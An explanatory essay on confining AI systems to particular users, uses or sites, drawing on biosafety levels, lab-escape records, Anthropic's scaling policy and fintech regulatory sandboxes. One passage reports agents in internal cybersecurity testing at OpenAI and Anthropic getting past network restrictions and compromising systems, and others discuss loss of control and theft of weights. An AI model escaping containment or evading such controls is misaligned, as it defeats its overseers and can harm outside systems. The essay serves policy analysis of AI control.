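# Confining powerful AI to designated domains or sites as a safety strategy

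## What it means to confine an AI system

Confining an AI system means limiting where it may run, who may use it, what they may use it for, or for how long, to reduce the harm it could do. Suppose a developer has a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. The developer could run it only in a sealed facility, on computers with no outside connection, for a handful of its own staff. It could offer the model to fifty firms it has vetted and signed contracts with, roughly as the AI company Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Or it could offer the model to everyone. The model has the same abilities in all three cases, but the cases differ in who can reach it, what it can reach, and how much the developer can still undo afterwards.

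Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate two decisions that debates about AI release tend to run together: how capable a system may become, and who may obtain a given capability on what terms. Confinement concerns the second. It is a middle course between general release and a ban, and some people call it deployment zoning. (Xie (2025), in *AI Contextual Framework*, uses the zoning idea for a scheme of adaptation zones, non-adaptation zones and hybrids of the two.)

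The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable chips can run it. Developers of closed models keep the weights on servers they control and let users send in requests. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. The step to downloadable weights probably matters most for confinement, because nobody can recall the copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, points out.

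### What a boundary limits

A boundary is the limit a confinement sets, together with whatever enforces it, such as walls, contracts, licences or software. A boundary by place keeps the system inside a building or a mapped area. A boundary by user admits only particular people or organisations, usually after a check. A boundary by use or sector rules out certain purposes, such as weapons work, for all users. A boundary by country depends on nationality or jurisdiction, so it can admit one person and exclude a colleague in the same room. A boundary by duration ends permission after a set period unless someone renews it.

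Confinement schemes can combine several kinds of limits. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate that would permit one system to operate for a stated use in a stated jurisdiction. The certificate would have an expiry date, and the issuer could revoke it early.

Some of these boundaries are much easier to enforce than others. An inspector can see whether a machine is inside a fence, but a request to find the weak point in a web server looks much the same whether or not the person asking owns the server. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 2* notes that skills like text comprehension and writing are dangerous or harmless depending on what people do with them. Developers who want to limit use therefore rely on filters and contracts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework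 of the chip maker NVIDIA, which lists both licence agreements that bar prohibited applications and technical restrictions on things like web browsing. Licence agreements are unlikely to restrain most of the people who cause concern, because those people don't expect to face consequences for breaking them.

### Chips, weights, access, actions, effects

A boundary also must be at some layer between the hardware and the outside world, and it usually leaves the other layers open.

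The lowest layer of confinement is the chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI development, describes a regime that moves every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. This mainly constrains training, which takes far more chips than running a finished model. If a catastrophically dangerous model ever existed, the regime would also have to cover every small cluster able to run it, which is a much larger task.

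Model weights are files, so guarding them is a matter of computer security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but the research it cites suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A stolen model would also be more dangerous than the version customers use, because a thief could cheaply remove its safety training. Toh and Jain cite a team that did this to Meta's open-weight model Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

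Even if the weights are perfectly secure, access can leak when a customer shares a password, or when a permitted user gets a forbidden answer by rephrasing the question or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. A boundary around one model also doesn't restrict a second model with the same abilities. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) lists three ways around gated access: the model leaks, someone replicates it, or someone independently builds an equivalent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that limits on AI will erode constantly, because the core techniques are common knowledge and AI has no physical bottleneck like the one for nuclear weapons. This seems right about the capability in general, but a boundary could still hold one particular system for a while.

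The action layer matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives examples of limits at this layer, such as preventing a system from sending commands to industrial equipment, blocking its internet access, or letting it run only tools from an approved list. Writing such limits into the model's instructions does not count as enforcing them. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) explains that the model in an agent operating laboratory instruments may misread or misapply its instructions, so a check outside the model has to block out-of-range commands before they reach the hardware.

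Effects are the hardest layer to confine, partly because nobody wants to confine all of them. If a model in a sealed room finds a flaw in a popular program, every copy outside has the same flaw, and the finding is useless until someone tells the program's maker. But, as *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) observes, every disclosure that helps defenders also informs attackers. Any useful confinement therefore requires someone to decide which results to release.

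### What confinement might achieve

The simplest benefit is that fewer people are exposed when something goes wrong.

Confinement can also produce evidence about a system before its wider release. In a staged release, the developer admits progressively larger groups and watches for malfunctions and vulnerabilities at each step. This evidence is limited, because tests on a hosted model provide little information about modified copies of it, which is why Toh and Jain argue that evaluations of a base model do not transfer to the versions other people make from its weights. Careful corporate users will also probably try fewer unusual things than the public would.

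A third benefit is that a confined model is easier to withdraw. A developer that hosts its model can monitor use, slow it down, cut off a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once or retire the model. The developer loses these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded.

The last is time to prepare defences. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes managed access as a head start in which defenders can fix flaws and distribute the patches before attackers have the same tool. This interval is called an adaptation buffer. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, prefers making good use of such buffers to trying to stop the spread of capability, which she considers less realistic and more authoritarian. One estimate of the ideal length, from the game-theoretic model in *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), is about 168 days under the model's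 own assumptions. However, only defenders inside the boundary get the head start, while a hospital or small software firm outside it has to wait, as attackers do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) lists how long different defenders would need to obtain an adequate substitute, and what it would cost them, among the quantities that remain unmeasured.

### Misuse, accidents, and systems that work against their operators

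How much a boundary helps depends on the hazard. In misuse, a person wants to do harm and the system makes it easier. In an accident, nobody wants harm, but the system makes a mistake or its user misunderstands it. A third hazard is a system that pursues something its operators do not want and works around their attempts to stop it.

Vetting users guards against misuse but does little about accidents, since a reputable engineer can receive bad advice as easily as anyone else. Limits on where a system is used and what it can do help more with accidents, because they reduce what a mistake can affect. These limits are also incomplete. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that even a system with no authority to act alone can help a malicious user or mislead a well-meaning one.

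If a system works against its operators, the boundary has to keep the system in. The extreme outcome is loss of control, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines as people no longer being able to reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The panel, which the UN General Assembly established, describes a milder case in its thematic brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity training and testing got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, with no human directing the individual steps. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports escapes from Anthropic's internal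 testing as well. A stricter customer list would not have prevented any of this, because the agents were in internal testing with no customers involved.

The developers responded by tightening their containment. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, doubts that this is enough, because the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the systems' capabilities. This is especially a problem for confinement because people won't revoke access or repair a boundary in response to a leak they haven't noticed.

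### The arithmetic of leaks

A leak occurs when the confined thing, access to it, or its effects pass the boundary without permission. Confinement aims to limit exposure, which is easier with very few parties let in. It also aims to gather evidence and prepare defences, which is easier with more, though each additional holder is another place where a leak can start.

Suppose *n* organisations hold the same thing, and each has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, independently of the rest. One holder gets through the year without a leak with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

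1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) applies the same formula to viruses escaping from laboratories, where the exponent is the number of labs times the number of years.

| Yearly chance of a leak, per holder | 50 holders | 120 holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 11% |
| 1% | 39% | 70% |
| 5% | 92% | 99.8% |

If each holder has a 1% chance of a leak per year, fifty holders have a 39% chance of at least one leak within the year, and 120 holders have a 70% chance. The risk also grows over time, so fifty holders reach even odds of a leak in a little under seventeen months.

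The 1% is illustrative, not based on any record of AI leaks, and the answer depends heavily on it. Estimates of escapes from biological laboratories have the same problem, even though the data are better. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculates the chance of at least one escape from 30 laboratories over ten years. It is 45% with a yearly rate per laboratory that he derives from US government statistics, and 0.03% with the rate that the virologist Ron Fouchier calculated for his own laboratory.

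It also matters whether holders have the weights or only access to the model. If fifty firms send requests to a hosted model, all fifty have access, but there may be only one holder of the weights. The developer can close a misused account, but a stolen copy of the weights is permanent, so the two kinds of leak need separate values of *n* and *p*, and one should not add them up as if they were equally bad.

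Some holders are also less careful than others. If 49 of the fifty each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and the last has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%, compared with 5% if all fifty were at 0.1%. Here, removing the careless holder reduces the risk far more than halving the list.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that leaks are independent, since fifty firms may well rely on the same cloud provider or login software. In the extreme case, where either all of them leak together or none does, the chance of any leak in a year falls from 39% to 1%, but any leak would involve all fifty firms. The average number of leaks is still 0.5 a year. This would be an improvement for weights, since one stolen copy does about as much damage as fifty, but it could easily be worse for access, because the developer would face fifty compromised customers on the same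 day.

That comparison keeps *p* fixed, but in practice people often estimate *p* from each holder's own precautions and leave out the shared cause. If fifty holders each have a 0.1% yearly risk, the total is about 5%. Adding a 5% yearly chance that a common supplier fails and exposes everyone raises it to nearly 10%. Klotz and Sylvester recount a dispute over a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas that involved this kind of error. The US Department of Homeland Security first put the risk of an escape at over 70% across fifty years and later cut it to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee rejected the lower figure, partly for its "inappropriate treatment of dependencies".

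### What to ask of a particular confinement

The formula does not show whether a leak matters, which depends on the actual boundary. The first step is to establish what the boundary was meant to contain, at which layer and against which hazard, since a scheme can keep weights secret and still fail to prevent misuse. The second is to identify who enforced it, because a developer, a government and a customer under contract have different reasons to be strict and are not equally likely to notice a failure. The third is to check what leaked, though a record with no leaks may only mean that nobody was looking.

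Few boundaries on AI systems stay where developers first set them, so it matters why they move. A developer may widen a boundary because tests went well, which is how staged release is meant to work. It may also do so because a competitor has started selling the same capability, in which case the wider release provides little evidence about whether the model is safe.

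## Biosafety levels in laboratories

Microbiologists have confined dangerous organisms in graded steps for about fifty years, and AI developers took the idea from them. A laboratory works at one of four biosafety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms and work. The usual American reference is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), now in its sixth edition, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) first issued in 1984.

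### Choosing a level and keeping to it

A laboratory chooses its biosafety level by assessing the agent, meaning the microbe or toxin it plans to handle, and the procedure. Staff first ask how easily the agent infects people, how ill it makes them, whether it spreads through the air, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. They then consider the procedure, because growing litres of a virus puts far more of it into the air than testing one blood sample does. A hospital can test blood for HIV at level 2, for instance, while a laboratory that grows the virus in large volumes needs level 3.

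| Level | Typical agents | At the bench | In the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strains not known to make healthy adults ill | Open bench, gloves, hand-washing | A door and a sink |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Cabinet for work that splashes or makes droplets | Restricted entry, equipment to sterilise waste |
| 3 | Agents that can kill when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | All open work inside a cabinet | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward and is not recirculated |
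| 4 | Deadly agents that often lack a treatment, such as Ebola | Sealed cabinet, or a full suit with its own air supply | Isolated zone, filtered air, decontamination of everything that leaves |

The primary barrier is the equipment at the bench, mainly the biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. The secondary barrier is the building, which has to contain whatever gets past the cabinet. Both barriers depend on staff to label vials correctly, sterilise waste for long enough and report needlestick injuries.

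Outside inspection is less consistent than the engineering standards. CDC describes the biosafety manual as advisory, and the institution's own biosafety officer and committee usually do the routine checks. Institutions that take NIH money for work with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different sources) must also follow NIH's guidelines. Laboratories that hold pathogens or toxins on a federal list of "select agents" must register and admit inspectors from CDC or the Department of Agriculture. A privately funded laboratory working with an unlisted organism may never be inspected for biosafety by the federal government.

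### Asilomar and the loosening of the rules

The NIH guidelines grew out of research whose hazards nobody knew. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread among people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. They also recommended using weakened host bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

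In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines that set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. Competition put pressure on the rules almost at once. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, one of several racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the clones.

Most of the evidence that followed was reassuring. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. To test the danger directly, NIH scientists working at the highest containment level put the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH eased the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again over the next few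 years, until most routine gene splicing needed only the lowest precautions or none.

This is probably the best example of a boundary that widened for a good reason. Scientists used the delay to run the decisive test inside the boundary. The result stayed valid because the same strain of *E. coli* was no more dangerous in 1985 than in 1978. They were also lucky that their worst fears were wrong.

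### How well containment has held

The record with known pathogens is more mixed. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with smallpox, ten months after the world's last natural case. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, and she died in September. Her mother caught the disease and survived. An official inquiry thought the virus had probably travelled up a service duct, but a court that tried the university the next year was not convinced, and the route is still unknown. The World Health Organization (WHO) had already found the laboratory below standard, but work continued while its head tried to finish his research before a planned closure at the end of the year.

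Governments then destroyed or handed over their smallpox stocks until only two official repositories remained, one American and one Russian. This officially cut the number of holders in the leak formula to two, but in July 2014 staff moving a laboratory on the NIH campus in Maryland found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in cold storage.

SARS, a respiratory disease that killed several hundred people in 2003, came back from laboratories after health authorities had stopped the epidemic. In August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore caught it while working on West Nile virus. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* attributes the infection to samples contaminated with the SARS virus, in a level-3 laboratory with poor records, faulty equipment and air-filter problems. The student had contact with 84 people and infected none. In December a researcher in Taipei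 caught SARS in a level-4 laboratory. The worst case was in Beijing in spring 2004, where workers at the national virology institute handled virus that they wrongly believed they had inactivated. The infection spread to a nurse and to relatives, and one student's mother died.

The largest known release came from a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made brucellosis vaccine for animals. In mid-2019 the factory used expired disinfectant, and live bacteria escaped in its exhaust air. Brucellosis causes recurring fever and joint pain and can become chronic. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists sixteen escapes and reports that 10,528 people were infected in Lanzhou, more than 99% of the human cases on the list. Most of the sixteen escapes caused no known infections, so the average number of cases per escape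 would be a poor guide to a typical one.

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, incident databases and media reports. Apart from the escapes, they found 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. The Beijing student's mother is not among the eight, because she did not work in a laboratory. About half of the 309 had the same kind of *Salmonella*, 109 of them in a single American outbreak among students and laboratory employees. Mistakes in procedure caused 69% of the infections, and needle injuries another 7%. Only three infections involved agents in the most dangerous group. Far fewer people work with those agents, so the figure doesn't show that level-4 laboratories are safer per worker, though stricter precautions may also have kept it low.

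These counts are certainly too low. Of the 309 infections, 238 were in the United States and eleven in China, which probably reflects where people publish such reports more than where accidents happen. Blacksell and colleagues say their data "could only represent the tip of the iceberg". A later review, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025), found 712 infections for 2000 to 2024. Three extra years can hardly explain so large a rise, so much of it presumably comes from a wider search. Genetic evidence in *Genomic population structure associated with repeated escape of Salmonella enterica ATCC14028s* also points to several unreported escapes of one standard laboratory strain around the world. Its close relatives are now found in rivers and on vegetables, and they still infect people.

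The number of SARS escapes from laboratories depends on how they are counted. Blacksell and colleagues list three incidents, while *Epidemiological indicators* lists six because it counts four escapes from the same Beijing laboratory separately.

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of the people or laboratories at risk as well as a count of accidents, and the American select-agent programme is one of the few sources of both. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* states that CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010. Eleven involved an infection, with no deaths and no onward spread. About 10,600 people had approved access in 2010. If that was typical of the period, roughly 1.5 workers in 10,000 caught an infection each year, and there were nearly sixty reported releases for every infection. This is a good record, but it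 comes from laboratories that have to report releases and admit inspectors, so it would be a mistake to apply it to other laboratories.

According to the same paper, there were 38 level-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010–11. By 2023, researchers at King's College London and George Mason University had counted about fifty in operation and more than a dozen planned or under construction. If the yearly risk of an escape from each laboratory has stayed the same, the expected number of escapes each year has risen by about a third.

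Oversight has not kept pace, and no single US agency is responsible for all high-containment laboratories. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more transmissible or deadly, until a stricter policy was ready. He also asked for a strategy for overseeing research without federal funding, which existing rules mostly don't cover. WHO inspects the two smallpox repositories, but no global body has a general right to enter other level-4 laboratories. An international standard for managing biological risk has existed since 2019, though Blacksell and colleagues note that accreditation requires substantial investment.

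### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely after" the biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). A model's capabilities determined its level, and each level came with two sets of precautions. Containment measures were meant to stop anyone from stealing the weights and to stop the model from escaping during internal use. Deployment measures were meant to stop users, including the company's own staff, from using the model to do harm.

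| Level | Capability | Containment | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, misuse detection |
| ASL-3 | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive unaided | Non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights; theft expensive even for states | Automated misuse detection, fast response to bypasses, intensive expert attack tests |
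| ASL-4 and above | To be defined before training an ASL-3 model | Undefined | Undefined |

Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the precautions for them. According to a footnote, the company might lower a model's level if society's defences improved, but should not lower it on the grounds that other companies' models were already dangerous.

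Other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published broadly similar frameworks with their own names and thresholds. Twelve companies had one by the time *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored them against 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would still have scored only 54%. The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million if they violate it.

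Anthropic has revised its own framework several times. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions and some early lapses, such as a round of tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second version, in October 2024, doubled the interval between full evaluations to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first switched on ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick the model than to steal it. No single change looks decisive, and some were sensible, but most made the policy easier to comply with.

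The third version, of 24 February 2026, was a rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", citing a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have adequate safety measures. It will also publish risk reports every three to six months. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments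 made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that many close observers think the company broke its word. Anthropic could answer that the policy always allowed revisions, and that it changed the rule before the rule required it to stop. This defence seems weak given the 2023 footnote, which anticipated pressure from competitors and ruled it out as an excuse for lower standards. A promise to stop also gives outsiders little assurance if the company can rewrite it as the stopping point approaches. The earlier levels did have an effect, though. Anthropic (2026) says that the need to comply with ASL-3 pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, at a reasonable cost.

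A revision in April 2026 made explicit that Anthropic might still pause when the policy did not require it. On 10 November the company told investors that, based on what it expected of future models, it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Twenty days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026). Anthropic took these steps after dropping its pledge to pause, which is some evidence that it takes the risk seriously, but it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. Amodei asks for legislation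 that would apply such limits to every frontier developer (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

### How far the comparison holds

A virologist can usually look up the hazard of an agent before opening the vial, but no one can do this for a new AI model. The 2023 policy notes that the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs cover systems nobody has built. Around the time of the UK's AI safety summit that year, Anthropic compared the situation to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power.

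Developers therefore have to find the hazard by testing, but the tests have been less decisive than the level system requires. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. AI differs most from Asilomar in how soon an answer about one model may be out of date, which can be a matter of months. The participants at Asilomar also faced an unknown hazard, but they could settle the question about one strain of bacteria and rely on the answer for decades.

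A mistaken test can let dangerous material out of a secure laboratory. In 2015 a US Army laboratory in Utah shipped live anthrax that its staff thought they had killed, and the Beijing SARS outbreak began with a similar error. In both cases the physical barriers held, but people carried the material past them because they believed it was safe. A developer that releases a model after a flawed evaluation makes much the same mistake, and stricter security around the weights would not prevent it.

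Research laboratories and AI companies also have different purposes. A laboratory can publish what it learned and keep the virus inside, so strict containment is inconvenient and expensive but leaves its main product intact. (Some of that knowledge is itself dangerous, which is one argument for managed access to AI tools for biology.) An AI company earns its revenue from people outside using its models. Even ASL-3 was meant only to keep a model's weights in and filter what users could get from it, not to keep the public from using it. The vaccine plant in Lanzhou is a closer parallel than any level-4 laboratory, because it handled a dangerous organism in bulk to make something for sale. A single plant is weak evidence, but it is worrying that the largest release on record came from there.

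Anyone who steals a model's weights has a perfect copy that can last indefinitely, whereas an outbreak can end through quarantine, as it did in Beijing, or fail to start, as in Singapore. But a virus multiplies without anyone's help, while stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them on suitable hardware. A model able to copy itself between computers would remove that difference. AI boundaries also face more deliberate attacks. Most laboratory accidents are slips by people who would be the first to fall ill and so have a strong reason to be careful, whereas AI developers have to defend against thieves and users who are actively looking for a way through. Laboratory accident rates, even good ones, are therefore a poor guide to how often AI boundaries will fail.

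Defenders of the analogy can concede nearly all of this and still argue for graded precaution, which means deciding in advance which dangers call for which safeguards, applying light rules to harmless systems, and tightening or relaxing the rules as evidence arrives. They can add that biosafety itself now relies less on fixed lists. CDC calls risk assessment the core principle of its manual, and the fourth edition of WHO's laboratory manual, from 2020, moved away from the four levels toward precautions chosen case by case. In the third version of its policy, Anthropic similarly stopped listing controls for future levels, which it had found "overly rigid", and asked instead for a strong argument that the risk is low.

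That reply is reasonable, and graded precaution is probably better than treating every model alike. But a flexible standard depends more on whoever judges the argument. A laboratory with select agents has to satisfy federal inspectors who can suspend its registration. Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review some of its risk reports and publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release. Since April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company has been able to request such a review.

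## Regulatory sandboxes, from fintech to AI

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which firms test products, often on real customers, under adapted rules. The regulator can refuse a firm entry or stop a test, which the outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports cannot do. Sandboxes began in finance, and several governments now offer them to AI companies.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, popularised the term "regulatory sandbox". It wanted to help small financial-technology ("fintech") companies test new products. A start-up with an automated investment adviser, for example, needed a licence before it could find out whether anyone would use the product, but investors hesitated to fund the licence while the firm's legal position was unclear. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) proposed a "safe space"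 where firms could try such products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. The FCA opened applications in June 2016.

### How a firm goes through the British sandbox

A firm first sends the FCA a description of its product and a plan for testing it. The FCA then judges the application against five criteria. The product must be meant for the UK financial market, it must be genuinely new, and consumers must stand to benefit. The firm must also need the FCA's support, which rules out firms that could simply apply for an ordinary licence, and it must be ready to test, usually with a working version. In its guide for applicants, the FCA promises an answer within two or three weeks.

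If the firm looks eligible, FCA staff work through the testing plan with it, and the firm enters the sandbox only when both sides agree on it. Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, the plan must include a timetable, measures of success, a limit on customers or transactions, safeguards, a risk assessment and an exit strategy.

The firm then receives one or more legal tools. The most common in the first year was a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the agreed test. The FCA can also waive one of its own rules, explain how a rule applies, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action over the test. Such a letter protects the firm only from the FCA, so customers can still hold the firm liable. The guide warns applicants that the sandbox "is not a regulatory exempt space".

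The FCA sets a strict limit on customer numbers for each test instead of applying a standard cap. The limit should still be high enough to produce statistically useful data, and the FCA may also restrict the type of customer. A test generally lasts up to six months.

The standards aim to protect ordinary retail customers from the risk of the experiment. These customers can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and can turn to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme if the firm fails. Sophisticated customers may agree to weaker protection. The FCA also adds safeguards to suit the product, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives examples. Firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. A company that promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95%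 of the value without interest had to hold extra capital to cover those loans. In a test of automated financial advice, customers received the software's report at once but were told not to act on it until a human adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that the advice was suitable.

At the end of the test, the firm submits a report and leaves the sandbox. If it wants to continue, it can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence. Every firm also needs a plan for ending the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. In the first year, one firm used its plan because too few customers had signed up.

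### Evidence from finance

The FCA reviewed its first two cohorts itself. It accepted 50 of 146 applicants, though the FCA (2026) later gave the number accepted as 55, and 41 firms had tested or were testing by October 2017. Three quarters of the first cohort completed their tests. About 90% of those firms went on towards a wider launch, and at least 40% received investment during or after the test. Around a third of the first cohort's testers significantly changed their business model because of what they had learned, which is probably the best sign that the tests produced real information. However, the review has no comparison group, and the FCA had chosen these firms for being innovative and ready, so many of them might have done well anyway.

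In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) compare firms that had already entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that would enter in later batches. All of them eventually passed the FCA's selection, so a difference in fundraising is less likely to come from a difference in quality. The sample has 56 firms and runs from 2014 to mid-2019.

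After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital over two years, or roughly $700,000 relative to the average deal. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. This second result is easier to interpret because the firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and percentage changes are awkward when most values are zero. Cornelli and colleagues also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar fintechs that never entered, and found almost the same effect on capital. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the matched firms.

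Selection could still explain some of this. A firm might apply just as its product is about to succeed, or delay raising money until it has a place in the sandbox. Early and late entrants looked similar in age and in whether they already had revenue, which partly eases the first worry. The most informative comparison would be with firms that narrowly missed selection, but the FCA does not publish the names of firms it rejects.

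The effect was stronger for younger and smaller firms, and the extra money came especially from foreign and first-time investors, who presumably know least about a company. Cornelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the FCA's supervision reassures investors. That helps the firms but doesn't show that their products were safe. Investors may even take a place in the sandbox as official approval, although a firm is there partly because nobody has tested its product on the market yet.

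Evidence on harm to customers is much thinner. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), which covers 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries, found no recorded customer complaint against a sandbox firm. This is mildly reassuring, but about three quarters of the sandboxes dated from 2018 or later, and many had few firms. About half of the regulators in CGAP and the World Bank's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) had changed a rule after live testing, so the tests seem to have taught regulators something. The survey was small, though, with responses from 31 of the 62 regulators contacted.

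Some sandboxes attracted few firms. Australia's first version, from December 2016, let fintechs operate for twelve months without a licence if they kept within limits on their customers and their exposure. Only one start-up used it in the first seven months, and the government later doubled the period and admitted more kinds of product. Other regulators opened sandboxes but had no suitable applicants. In Singapore, three quarters of applications ended with the firm withdrawing or going ahead without the sandbox. The World Bank cites a survey in which regulators' advice desks had helped 2,163 firms, while their sandboxes had helped 180. Most firms apparently want advice on how the rules apply, which doesn't require a live experiment.

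The FCA's regulatory sandbox in Britain has plenty of applicants, but it has become much harder to get into. The FCA accepted about a third of applications to the first seven cohorts. It has taken applications all year round since August 2021 (McKee and Troullinou, 2022, *The Evolution of the FCA Sandbox*). In the year to March 2026 it accepted 14 out of 142, though a few of the rest may still be waiting for a decision. The FCA most often refuses applicants because they don't need support or aren't genuinely innovative, according to *Theme 4*, its page of statistics on its innovation services.

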